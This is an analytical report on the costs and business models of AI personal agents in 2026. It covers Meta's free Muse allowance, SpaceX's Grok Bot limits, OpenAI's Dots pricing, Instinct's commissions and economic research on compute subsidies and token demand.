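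A Gizmodo reporter spent launch day trying to use up the allowance. Muse drew the reporter's portrait in code, composed a tune, built two video games and a website, and produced 50 variations on the tune with 50 matching animations. Muse reported that this used about 6% of the week's tokens. A 3D adventure game, which took several attempts, and an imitation Mac desktop brought the total to 11%. Someone who did the same every day would have nearly a quarter of the allowance left at the end of the week.

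### What 100 million tokens are worth

The allowance would cover about 34 of the 50-step tasks priced earlier, which use nearly three million tokens each. At the list prices of Muse Spark, the model that powered Muse at launch, those tasks would cost about $22 a week with caching, or $97 a month. That is about a quarter of what SemiAnalysis found a $20 Claude plan was worth in June. Meta's list prices are low, so the gap in the amount of work done is probably smaller.

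The $22 figure is based on the assumption that Meta's meter counts cached text in full. If the meter ignored cached text, the same allowance would cover about 750 tasks, worth $500. Gizmodo's experiment suggests that the meter does count it. The reporter made about nine large requests and used 11 million tokens, or 1.2 million per request. If each step added as much text as in the worked task, each request took about 30 steps if cached text counts, and nearly 500 if it doesn't. Thirty is much more plausible for a crude video game. However, the only evidence for the token count is Muse's own report of its usage.

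If all of the first 10 million users used their full allowance every week, the tokens would cost $11.7 billion a year at list prices. Actual use is almost certainly far lower.

### Ten million users in six weeks

On Meta's earnings call of 21 October, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent. About a quarter of them used it on any given day. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that shopping was the most common use and that the average purchase was over $200. Stripe had to raise its credit limits in the first week because people were buying more than either company had expected.

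East Money's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), which includes an abridged Chinese translation of the call, adds that more than a quarter of users shopped with Muse. The $200 average order included travel, so a few expensive flights could account for much of it. Meta did not say how often people bought anything.

Zuckerberg also said Muse had started at more than twice the level of Threads, Meta's text-based social network. Osmonbekov takes this to mean the number of people who set Muse up, but in the translation it refers to how many kept using Muse. The translation is more likely to be right, because Threads had 100 million sign-ups within a week of its launch in 2023.

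Outside estimates also show a fast start. Dong (2026), in *扎克伯格杀回来了，但Meta还没赢*, reports that Muse reached 5 million downloads in the United States in 22 days, compared with 56 days for ChatGPT, 103 for Grok and 492 for Claude. Meta could promote Muse to the 3.6 billion people who use its apps each day, an advantage OpenAI and Anthropic did not have. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that people wanted a free agent more than they had wanted a free chatbot.

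The daily figure is more informative, but Muse was only six weeks old at the time, so many of the people using it on a given day had just installed it. Zuckerberg said people who had used it longer were more likely to stay, which is true of almost any app because those who dislike it leave early.

### What Muse costs Meta

Meta has not published the cost of serving Muse. The table shows a rough range for 10 million users under a few different assumptions about use, based on Muse Spark's list prices.

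| How people use Muse | Cost per year at list prices |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses the full allowance | $11.7bn |
| A quarter run one 50-step task a day, without caching | $3.5bn |
| Everyone uses 11% of the allowance each week | $1.3bn |
| A quarter run one 50-step task a day, with caching | $0.6bn |
| A quarter run one 20-step task a day, with caching | $0.2bn |

The last two cases are probably closest to actual use in the autumn of 2026. A restaurant booking should take far fewer than 50 steps. Even the Gizmodo reporter, who was trying to waste tokens, used only 11% in a day. If serving a token costs Meta half its list price, the $0.6 billion falls to $0.3 billion.

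Other factors raise Muse's costs. It will often lose its cached text while it waits for a reply, which could bring its costs some way towards the $3.5 billion. The virtual machines add less. At the 8 cents an hour that Anthropic charges developers, half an hour a day for 2.5 million users would cost about $37 million a year. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, which Zuckerberg said had improved Muse's answers and made people more likely to keep using it. Muse Wonder probably costs more per token to run than Muse Spark.

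Zuckerberg told investors that Muse currently uses a lot of computing power, but that he expected it to become more than ten times as efficient within a year. One way to achieve this is distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Meta is working on a lighter model that it hopes will match Muse Wonder. A tenfold gain in a year is ambitious but not absurd, since OpenAI reported that one of its models cost seven times as much as another on everyday tasks.

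Meta needs such a gain because it wants billions of users and is building capacity for more than a billion over the next few years. It could afford Muse at its present size without one. But if 250 million users each ran one 50-step task a day, the cost at list prices would be about $61 billion a year, nearly as much as Meta's total revenue in the third quarter. A tenfold improvement would cut that to about $6 billion, unless people responded by giving Muse longer tasks.

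### How Meta plans to earn the money back

Meta plans to charge merchants a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. Consumers will pay only if they want more tokens or more advanced models. Business owners can also subscribe to use Muse at work or to find customers.

A 1% commission on a $200 order is $2, enough to pay for three 50-step tasks at list prices. But most tasks don't end in a purchase, so commissions from shoppers have to cover everyone else's use as well as their own.

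Suppose 100 people have set up Muse, and 25 of them run one 50-step task on an average day. Their use costs about $510 a month at list prices. If 25 people each place one $200 order a month, merchants sell $5,000 of goods through Muse, and Meta needs a commission of about 10% to break even. The break-even commission falls to 5% if serving a task costs half the list price, and to 0.5% if efficiency then improves tenfold. Merchants might accept 0.5% without much complaint, but Meta has not said what it will charge.

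Some of the most important merchants may refuse to deal with Muse. According to ClawBeat, Amazon quickly blocked it, citing data security. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard called the Personal Agent Protocol, which would let a shopper's agent deal directly with a shop's agent. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said adoption "will likely be uneven" because some businesses do not want to give up their direct relationship with customers.

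The fee may also replace money that Meta already earns. Clothing brands advertise on Instagram because people see the ads while they scroll. If Muse does the browsing, fewer people will see them, and a brand that also has to pay commission may spend less on advertising. Meta's gain from Muse would then be the commission minus the lost advertising revenue.

Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps, which bring in "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user. If that means $300, the apps earn $25 a month per user, while running one 50-step task a day would cost $20 a month at list prices. Muse could therefore earn slightly less per American user than Meta's apps and still cover its computing costs. But Zuckerberg's forecast is based on six weeks of shopping, and Meta had only begun to build the tools for collecting commission.

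Subscriptions are unlikely to cover much of the cost while the free allowance stays so large. A user would have to run nearly five 50-step tasks every day to use it up. To bring in $0.6 billion a year from $20 plans alone, Meta would need about 2.5 million subscribers, a quarter of everyone who had set up Muse by October. That estimate excludes the cost of serving those subscribers. Access to better models is probably a stronger reason to pay than extra tokens.

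Meta can also spread the cost of its models over other products. Zuckerberg described training as a large fixed cost, and said Meta should therefore sell as much high-margin use of its models as it can, through its developer service, Muse Code and a new business platform. None of these was a large source of income by the autumn. In the third quarter, Meta's apps earned $1.1 billion from sources other than advertising, mostly paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions. That was less than 2% of total revenue.

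### Advertising pays for now

Until Muse earns its own money, Meta intends to fund it from its main business, a cross-subsidy on a scale few rivals could match. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports an operating profit of $13.0 billion, which would have been $22.9 billion without a settlement with state attorneys general over young people's safety. Even if all 10 million users had used their full allowance for the whole quarter, the cost at list prices would have been about 13% of the $22.9 billion.

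Muse would cost Meta $11.7 billion if everyone used the full allowance, and Meta has carried larger losses than that for years. It expects Reality Labs, its division for virtual reality and smart glasses, to lose about $15 billion in 2027, which it describes as an improvement. Zuckerberg controls the company and has shown that he is willing to fund an unprofitable product for a long time, which makes the free tier more credible than it would be from a startup.

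Meta's cash is under more strain than its profits. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion in the year to the third quarter. Dong reports that this was Meta's first quarter of negative free cash flow since 2012 and that its long-term borrowing had risen from $28.8 billion to $80.9 billion in a year.

Muse's free tokens had almost nothing to do with the shortfall. Muse was available for only 23 days of the quarter. Even if it had had 10 million users from the first day, with 25% of them running one 50-step task daily, the tokens would have cost less than $40 million at list prices. Capital spending explains the change much better, as it rose by $15.5 billion from a year earlier to $34.9 billion. Meta is building data centres for models, advertising systems and business customers as well as for Muse, so only part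 of that spending is for Muse, and nobody outside the company can tell how much.

The larger threat to the subsidy may come from the courts. Hours before Meta published its results, a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. Meta plans to appeal. If it loses, it would have to pay more than one quarter's operating profit, and an agent that earns little would be an obvious place to save money.

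### Is Meta using up spare data centres?

If Meta built too many data centres, as its critics argued in July, Muse's free tokens cost it little. One sign of spare computing capacity was that few people seemed to seek out Meta's AI. In March, technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz said the number of people who deliberately use it was "nothing close" to ChatGPT's, according to Gizmodo.

Meta's executives said the opposite on their July earnings call. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said the company had received many offers for its computing "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". Li said that Meta was short of supply and had other profitable uses for any more computing it could get. She said "demand constrained" on the call, but Meta corrected this to "supply" in the transcript, which fits the rest of her answer.

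Meta's financial accounts suggest that it does not have large numbers of suitable chips standing idle. In both the second and third quarters, the company named payments to outside cloud companies as one of the reasons its infrastructure costs had grown, and a company with that much spare capacity would not normally rent more. The accounts are stronger evidence than executives' statements that the capacity is valuable, because executives who plan to spend up to $145 billion in a year have every reason to tell investors so.

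Meta could still be short of some chips while others are idle. On the July call, an analyst asked why Meta was buying computing from others while considering offers for its own, and whether the reason was timing or the difference between training and inference chips. Zuckerberg replied that demand far exceeded supply everywhere, but did not say which chips Meta was short of. Muse may well run partly on machines that are little used at night or unsuitable for training the newest models.

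On balance, the surplus explanation does not fit Meta's position when Muse launched. If other companies were offering more for the chips than Meta had paid, the opportunity cost of serving free users exceeded what the chips had cost. Meta was giving up rent to acquire users. Zuckerberg defended that choice in July, arguing that it would be foolish to sell all the computing for a short-term profit when Meta could build more valuable products on it. By early December, however, the market for servers seemed to be loosening. If rents keep falling, giving Muse away will cost Meta less, and the critics' explanation will become more accurate.

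### What Meta learns from free users

Meta may also benefit from the data Muse collects, although the company has limited what it can collect. Opting out of sharing queries with Meta does not seem to reduce the free allowance. In Meta's contributor tier for developers, by contrast, keeping data private costs far more. If data were Meta's main return from Muse, the company would have reason to charge users who opted out.

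The virtual machine could hold far more revealing material than a Facebook account, because Muse can connect to a person's email, calendar, bank and health apps. Meta's policies forbid its staff to look inside, but David Singleton, a Meta engineering executive, acknowledged to *Wired* that the company was technically able to, according to SiliconANGLE. Meta told Axios in September that it aimed to release a "Confidential VM", for which users would hold the keys, by the end of the year.

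Zuckerberg said in October that people would be able to connect Muse to Meta's other apps to improve the content and advertisements they see. The connection could earn Meta a lot of money without any advertisements in Muse itself. An airline, for example, would pay to know that someone is planning a holiday. How much Meta earns will depend on how many people agree to the connection, and on whether Meta asks for consent clearly or makes the connection the default.

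Meta can learn from how people use Muse even without reading their emails. In July Zuckerberg described a cycle in which a company learns from people's use of a product how to improve it, and the improvements attract more users. The most useful lessons for an agent may be mundane, such as which websites it fails on and which errands people trust it with. Meta learns more of this, from a wider range of people, with a generous free tier than it would with a subscription.

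### Whether the allowance will last

Meta seems to have kept the weekly allowance at 100 million tokens since launch. ClawBeat still reported about that amount on 22 September, and in October Zuckerberg said that the great majority of people would be able to use Muse for free. Unlike credits and free trials, the offer has no announced end date. But three months is too short to show that it is permanent, and Gizmodo's reporter already expected the terms to change.

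Meta can make the offer more or less generous without changing the 100 million figure. Moving free users to a smaller model would cost Meta less, though users might get less done with their tokens, while giving them Muse Wonder would make the allowance worth more. Changing how cached text is counted would have an even larger effect, since the same allowance covers 34 tasks under one method and 750 under another.

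Meta would find the free allowance harder to afford in poorer countries. Muse launched in the United States and Canada, where Meta earns far more advertising revenue per person than its worldwide average of about $5.70 a month. That average would not pay for one 50-step task a day at current list prices, but it would at a tenth of those prices. Until Zuckerberg's tenfold cost reduction arrives, Meta will probably have to choose between keeping the allowance large and offering Muse to everyone.

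## OpenAI's Dots and xAI's Grok Bot

Muse's two best-known competitors both require a paid subscription. Grok Bot, made by xAI (now part of SpaceX), costs at least $30 a month. OpenAI's Dots cost at least $100 a month when they launched in September 2026, and $20 from 2 December. Compute costs were still a problem for both companies. SpaceX cut its subscribers' allowances within three months of Grok Bot's launch, and OpenAI kept Dots from most of its subscribers until it had cheaper models to run them on.

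### Grok Bot's growth and the cut in allowances

In August 2026, SpaceX launched Grok Bot, which browses websites, drafts emails and processes invoices. By early October it had 800,000 paid weekly users, twice as many as in September, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Grok Bot is growing fast*. Businesses were the fastest-growing group of customers. Much of this growth came after Meta began offering Muse for free, so a free rival did not stop people from paying, at least at first.

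Musk told analysts on 20 October that he had never seen a product grow faster, and that subscribers were using it more each week. Rising use suggests that subscribers value the product, but because they pay a flat price, it also raises the company's computing costs without raising revenue per subscriber.

Less than two weeks later, subscribers were complaining that their allowances had suddenly shrunk, and TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) collected some of their accounts. One user reported going from using 56% of the allowance to 100% in an hour. Another thought SpaceX had halved the cap, and a third calculated that Grok Bot now cost three times as much for the same work. Some were angry that SpaceX had not warned them.

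On 1 November a subscriber who had reached their usage limit four days early asked Musk for a reset. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’*, the subscriber did not normally reach the limit. Musk replied that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue". He asked another unhappy customer whether a bigger plan would be too expensive. SpaceX has not published the size of the cut or what Grok Bot costs to run, and it is unclear whether the change affected every plan.

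### How a paid plan can lose money

xAI's *Pricing* describes a pool of AI use that subscribers can spend on Grok Bot, chat, images, voice and the code editor Cursor. The pool refills every week, and customers who empty it can buy more. The free plan includes a limited number of agent requests but not Grok Bot, which starts with the Premium plan. The last column of the table uses an invented cost of $6 a month to serve the amount of use in the Plus plan.

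| Plan | Monthly price | Use included, compared with Plus | Price per Plus-sized unit | Result if the customer uses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus (no Grok Bot) | $8 | 1 | $8.00 | $2 profit |
| Premium | $30 | 4 | $7.50 | $6 profit |
| Super | $100 | 15 | $6.67 | $10 profit |
| Ultra | $200 | 50 | $4.00 | $100 loss |

Large plans are cheaper per unit, so SpaceX can lose money on the customers who pay most. In this example, an Ultra customer becomes unprofitable after using two-thirds of the allowance. If each unit cost SpaceX $8 instead of $6, every plan except Plus would be unprofitable for customers who used their full allowance. Part of each plan's price also pays for features of the social network X, which leaves less for computing.

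The Premium plan also covers few tasks. At the list prices of Meta's Muse Spark, $30 pays for about 45 of the 50-step tasks priced earlier, or three every two days, though Grok's own cost per task may be higher or lower. A small business that has Grok Bot process its invoices could easily need more than that.

In October, Grok Bot was still small enough for SpaceX to run at a loss. If all 800,000 users were on the $30 plan, they would bring in $24 million a month. If serving them cost twice that, SpaceX would lose $72 million a quarter, about a sixth of the $431 million operating profit that its AI division made in the third quarter. But the number of users had just doubled in a month. After three more doublings, the same loss per user would total $576 million a quarter, more than the division's entire third-quarter profit. Musk probably had this growth in mind when he called the cost unsustainable.

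Musk may also have been considering what the chips could earn elsewhere. Revenue at SpaceX's AI division rose from $813 million to $7.56 billion in a year, and Osmonbekov reports that much of the increase came from leasing data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Musk said that customers were renewing these leases at higher prices, and that next year new computing equipment might pay for itself within six months. If so, SpaceX would give up a lot of rent by using that equipment for Grok Bot.

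A Grok Bot subscription could therefore cover the electricity and the wear on the chips and still bring in less than a tenant would pay. Musk's statement is consistent with revenue falling short of either those costs or the rent. He told analysts that SpaceX aimed to divide its computing equally between its own products and its tenants, though he thought Grok Bot might use most of it. Cutting allowances lets SpaceX add subscribers while taking less capacity from tenants.

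### Dots go from $100 to $20

OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September, three weeks after Muse's launch. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Pro and Business Premium customers got one Dot at no extra charge, and that OpenAI intended to sell them additional Dots later. Pro starts at $100 a month.

At first, every Dot ran on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's largest model at the time. In early November, OpenAI's Adam Fry admitted that Dots were compute-heavy and said the company would have to become much more efficient before it could offer them widely. The next day, OpenAI announced a system that sends each task to a suitable model, including the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra, as Forlini reported.

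The table shows what the 50-step task would cost on three of OpenAI's models. The prices come from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), and from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*. The totals leave out a small charge for storing text in the cache. Terra's total is a range because its price for cached text is uncertain.

| Model | New input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 50-step task | Tasks a month the subscription would buy |
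|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $5.17 | 19 for $100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.75 | 27 for $20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $5 | $0.38 to $0.52 | 39 to 53 for $20 |

A $20 subscription buys more tasks on Sol than a $100 subscription bought on Astra. OpenAI could therefore cut its entry price by 80% without increasing the subsidy per customer, if most errands don't need the largest model. OpenAI reports that Terra, at a medium setting, matched Astra on a test of professional computer work. It has not published how often the router selects each model.

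In November, OpenAI began testing Dots with some subscribers to the $20 Plus plan (Dent, *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, 20 November 2026). On 2 December, it opened Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and, for the first time, to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

OpenAI would probably have brought Dots to the cheaper Plus plan even without competition from Muse, because it often gives new features to its most expensive plans first, as it did with Codex in 2025. Competition from Muse may have made it happen sooner. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, points out that Muse will watch eBay listings and flag missed emails for free.

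### What OpenAI changed in its other limits

On the day it launched Dots, OpenAI changed its plans for heavy users. It added a $500 plan with the largest allowance and a faster version of Codex. It reduced the allowance on the $200 plan, but removed the five-hour limit that had forced those subscribers to spread out their work. Conversations with a Dot did not count towards ChatGPT's limits.

Subscribers to the $200 plan had thus lost half their coding allowance and gained an agent. By FinOps LLM's measurements, the lost half was worth about $2,900 a month at list prices. That would pay for about 560 of the 50-step tasks on GPT-6 Astra, or 18 a day. Few people will give a Dot that many tasks, so OpenAI probably saved money on customers who had been using their whole allowance.

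Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has temporarily raised the limit on how much work a Plus subscriber's Dot can do in a day and has warned that the limit may fall. A subscriber who reaches it can still chat with the Dot but cannot have it start new tasks elsewhere until the limit resets. Work that a Dot starts in Codex counts towards the Codex allowance.

OpenAI is making a similar introductory offer to large organisations. Those on Enterprise plans pay nothing extra for Dots until billing starts on 14 January 2027. By giving notice in both cases, OpenAI may avoid the anger that SpaceX provoked, although Plus subscribers don't know how far their limit will fall.

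### LifeVal and the one-seventh claim

OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder tasks in LifeVal, the test it published on 2 November. This is its main evidence that Dots have become cheaper. The test covers errands, finding childcare, managing money and filling in government forms, according to OpenAI's *LifeVal*.

The most detailed account of the LifeVal test is *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (박, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. OpenAI started from surveys of how people spend their time, then asked 3,995 people which tasks they would most like an assistant to do, and chose 169 tasks. A model attempts each task several times, and its score is the average across all the tasks. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 49.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6%.

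A sevenfold saving is plausible, and most of it may come from lower prices per token. On the 50-step task, GPT-6.1 Sol is 6.9 times cheaper than GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI charges a fifth as much for new input and output and a tenth as much for cached text. If GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same per token as GPT-6.1 Sol, it could meet the claim even if it used as many tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says it uses fewer output tokens. Artificial Analysis found a smaller gap in its outside tests of general ability, where GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 a task, about 4.5 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol at $0.72.

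Comparing with GPT-6 Astra also makes the saving look larger. According to 박, GPT-5.6 scored 80.0% on LifeVal, almost the same as Astra, which cost 1.9 to 2.4 times as much at the same setting. Compared with GPT-5.6, the saving would be about three- to fourfold, assuming that the cost ratio also holds on the harder tasks. Much of the progress since September has therefore been in reversing the extra cost of the model that Dots launched with.

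Some LifeVal tasks are still expensive. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $20.04 per attempt, slightly more than a month of ChatGPT Plus. Even at one-seventh of that, or $2.86, seven such tasks would use up the monthly subscription price at list prices. The 50-step task fairly represents booking a restaurant or comparing a few flights, but finding a nursery for a child may take far more work.

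Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures. OpenAI released a 16-page paper with the test (凤凰网, *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准*, 2026), but not the full set of tasks, the scoring code or the margins of error (杨, *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, 2026). The scores may include partial credit, so 80.6% does not necessarily mean that the model finished 80.6% of the tasks. The published examples are mostly American, such as an application for food aid in Texas. OpenAI also used LifeVal for a year to guide its work on the models, so they may do better on these 169 tasks than on errands in general.

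The costs are estimates based on the prices a developer would pay, and OpenAI's own costs could have fallen by more or less than those prices. LifeVal covers only OpenAI's models, so it cannot show whether a Dot does a task more cheaply than Muse.

### Instinct's free agent and its waiting list

Instinct, a year-old startup with 14 employees, gives its agent away without a profitable business to fund it. The agent has no app. People text it, phone it or forward it emails, and it books their travel or cancels their unwanted subscriptions. Instinct plans to take commissions from merchants and has ruled out advertising because its founder, Noah Shinn, thinks ads would lead an agent to manipulate its users, according to 虎嗅网's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026).

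Commissions look more promising for Instinct than for Meta because Instinct's users buy a lot of travel. By October they were spending at a rate of about $1 billion a year, half of it on travel, and Shinn said some expensive hotels would pay 20% to 30% for a booking, as Huxiu reported. A 25% commission on a $200 room is $50, enough for about 75 of the 50-step tasks at Muse Spark's prices. Few other merchants will pay that much. If Instinct earned 5% on all of this spending, it would take in $50 million a year.

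For now, investors are paying for the free compute. Instinct raised $1 billion in September at a $10 billion valuation (Dotson, 2026, *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*). At Muse Spark's prices, that would pay for one 50-step task a day for 10 million people for about five months. Meta already has 10 million people signed up and could pay for the same use for years.

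Instinct therefore limits the number of users. People still needed an invitation in mid-October, and some were paying $300 for one on eBay. Its user base was growing by 10% to 11% a day, fast enough to double in about a week, while new computing clusters took months to arrive. The Information's *Personal AI App Instinct Faces Compute Crunch* reported that the company was using its early popularity to look for more capacity as Meta entered the market.

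Instinct has tried to reduce its costs by building its own inference system, which processes work in batches when the user isn't waiting for it. Shinn expects more than 90% of the tokens to be used for background work that users never see. This work is well suited to chips that would otherwise be idle at night, but it can also make a user who rarely sends a message expensive to serve.

### Google and Anthropic

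Google's developer service includes a free tier for building and testing managed agents, which run on Google's own machines. This is more like the free tokens that Chinese companies gave to developers than like Muse. Google's largest consumer giveaway, free subscriptions for Jio customers in India, has an end date.

Anthropic sells agents mainly for work, through its paid subscriptions and its hosting service for developers. It was short of chips in the third quarter, so it has little capacity to give away, and its prospectus lists failing to secure more computing power as a major risk, according to Forlini.

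### Who can afford to give an agent away

The four personal agents differ in how their suppliers limit use as well as in price.

| Agent | Lowest price in early December 2026 | What limits its use | Who covers a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Free | 100 million tokens a week | Meta's advertising business |
| Instinct | Free | Invitations, as of October | Investors |
| Dots | $20 a month | A daily limit on work | OpenAI's investors |
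| Grok Bot | $30 a month | A weekly pool shared with other products | SpaceX's other income |

Income from other products explains part of the pattern. Meta could serve 10 million free users out of its advertising profit, while OpenAI has no comparable business. If each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users gave a free Dot one 50-step task a week, the cost at Terra's list prices would be $20 billion to $27 billion a year, well above OpenAI's total revenue in 2025. Investors may not want to cover that cost. Forlini reports that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion even after it lowered its valuation. Samir Ahmed, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said there was no timetable for giving Dots to free users.

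But Instinct offers a free AI agent despite having almost no income, and SpaceX charges for its agent despite having large rocket and satellite businesses. Outside income seems to determine how many free users a company can support, and for how long, more than whether it can have them at all. Investors' money was enough for Instinct to start a free service but not to open it to everyone.

Spare capacity explains less about these prices. SpaceX had enough computing to lease some to competitors, yet it set the highest price of the four. Meta was renting extra capacity from cloud companies when it launched the most generous offer. Google leases from SpaceX, so it is unlikely to have many suitable chips idle either. All of these companies could earn revenue from more computing, but they differ in how much of that revenue they will give up to gain users.

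There is little sign that Muse is free because it is worse. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 about level with GPT-6 Astra on its index of coding agents. However, coding is a poor guide to how well an agent handles errands such as dealing with airlines and dentists, and no public test compares the four agents on these. Keverenge thinks a Dot is more useful to people who already do much of their work in ChatGPT, because it can draw on what ChatGPT remembers about them. This gives them a reason to stay with OpenAI, though the advantage comes from their history rather than a better model.

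A free agent's effect on the company's existing sales probably matters more. OpenAI and SpaceX earn money from subscriptions, and an agent is one of the best reasons to subscribe. If OpenAI gave Dots away, it would pay to serve the new users and lose some of the subscribers who now pay $20. Meta had few subscribers to lose when it launched Muse, and it hopes to earn commissions, which grow with the number of people who shop. Instinct is in the same position. For both, a monthly fee would keep out some of the customers whose purchases are supposed to pay for the service.

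## Whether giveaways change who wins

Giving away an agent wins its supplier lasting customers only if the low price attracts people and they stay when the terms become less generous. Economists have begun to model both conditions, and developers' purchase records provide some early evidence. There is also a legal question of whether a company that can afford to give its product away may do so to drive out competitors that can't.

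### What economic models predict

*The Trainer's Dilemma* (Hu, 2026) argues that free trials make users cheaper to serve by giving them practice. Novices write vague instructions and have to try again, so they use more computing than experts to get the same result. But people can take their skill to a rival, or move from one free trial to the next, so the company that paid for the training may never get the customer.

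In Hu's model, the best trial length first rises and then falls as users learn faster, presumably because very slow learners aren't worth training and very fast ones don't need long. The best length also increases with computing costs. Competing companies offer longer trials than a monopolist would, since each wants to lock users in before its rivals do. Data from early users offsets part of the cost, which lets companies with good models subsidise more.

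The result on computing costs depends on experts being cheaper to serve, and with agents they often aren't. If each attempt at a task costs 67 cents, a novice who sets one task a day and needs three attempts costs $2.01 a day, while an expert who sets five tasks and needs one attempt at each costs $3.35. SpaceX and OpenAI, the two companies that complained about the cost of their agents, also did the opposite of what works best in Hu's model. SpaceX cut Grok Bot's allowances, and OpenAI kept Dots off its cheaper plans. The prediction about competition fits companies' behaviour better. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic outbid each other for Y Combinator's startups.

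Some of what users learn is useful with only one model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that builds a product on a developer's model, as Cursor does. In the first of two periods, the developer sets a fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much information and how many tools to provide for adapting the model. The company gets better at adapting the model as it uses it. In the second period, a rival developer arrives. The company can switch to the rival's model, but its experience with the first model doesn't help it adapt the new one.

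The developer's best choice depends on how much the customer learns from using the model. If the customer learns little, the developer does best to charge a high fee, be fully open and let the customer leave. If the customer learns more, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness, because public tools would also make the rival's model easier to adopt. A low initial fee is best only when learning is very strong, since heavy early use then builds enough experience to keep the customer. Customers are harder to keep when they can apply that experience to the rival's model.

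In the same model, a small government subsidy for each use can benefit everybody, but it can also lead a developer that had been charging a low fee to raise it by more than the subsidy and become less open. For example, if the state paid 10 cents of a company's $1.00 fee and the developer then raised the fee to $1.25, the company would pay $1.15. This can happen only if the developer has the power to set its own terms. Haizhu district in Guangzhou pays part of local companies' token bills, but it is too small a market for any supplier to change its prices in response. South Korea avoids the problem by requiring the essential functions of its public service to be free.

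*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) identifies another limit to subsidies. In its model, one provider charges two competing firms to fine-tune an AI model (train it further on their own data) and to run it. Subsidised compute benefits consumers only when the costs of computing and of preparing data are relatively low. When those costs are high, policies that increase price competition between the firms work better. Beijing's city government has committed 100 million yuan a year to compute subsidies for AI companies. If the model is right, such a programme may do little for consumers at first and more as chips get cheaper.

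That result depends on firms improving their products through fine-tuning and on having a single provider. It is more relevant to public compute programmes than to Muse, whose users don't fine-tune anything and can choose another agent. Meta's offer is unusual because Meta earns its profit in a different market, and neither Xu's model nor Qian's includes such a supplier.

### How demand responds to price

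*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much more developers buy when tokens get cheaper. It uses daily records from OpenRouter, where more than 20 hosts may sell the same open-weight model at different prices. Comparing hosts of the same model on the same day removes the effect of quality differences between models. Across 32,539 observations, a 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens bought.

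Customers respond weakly to a host's price cuts. A host that halved its price would sell about 2.2 times as many tokens, but its revenue would grow by only 8%. If serving a token cost a quarter of the old price, the host's profit would fall by 28%. Demirer and colleagues expect the market as a whole to respond less than this, because much of a cheap host's gain comes from other hosts. Part of the measured effect also comes from OpenRouter's software, which takes price into account when it picks a host for customers who don't choose one. Over several years, though, cheaper tokens may lead companies to build products they would not otherwise have considered, an effect that daily data cannot capture.

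Developers also pay a lot for things other than benchmark scores. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same scores. Yet open models had only about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, the same as in January, after a peak of 45% in August. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that hobbyists favour cheap models, while businesses with critical tasks pay high prices for good ones.

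All these results come from OpenRouter, which Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate has just under 1% of the market in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Its customers are probably more sensitive to price than most, because they buy through a marketplace designed for switching.

A discount in 2026 came closer to a real experiment. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenAI halved the price of two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, for OpenRouter's customers. Three days into the offer, it cut list prices for everyone, by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, which brought the combined discounts to 60% and 90%. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares use during the offer with use in the 19 days before it.

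| | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Combined discount from 30 July | 60% | 90% |
| Daily tokens, compared with before | 5.6 times | 13.8 times |
| Implied spending, compared with before | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| List price after the offer, compared with before | 20% lower | 80% lower |

The spending figures are slightly too low because they apply the combined discount to the whole period. Even so, OpenAI clearly had to process far more tokens for each extra dollar. If Luna had originally cost a quarter of its list price to serve, and that cost hadn't changed, then at the lowest price OpenAI would have received 10 cents for every 25 cents it spent on computing.

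The discounts explain most of the increase. Both models had gone on sale only on 9 July, so their use would probably have grown anyway, but use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which launched the same day and stayed at full price, grew by only 11%.

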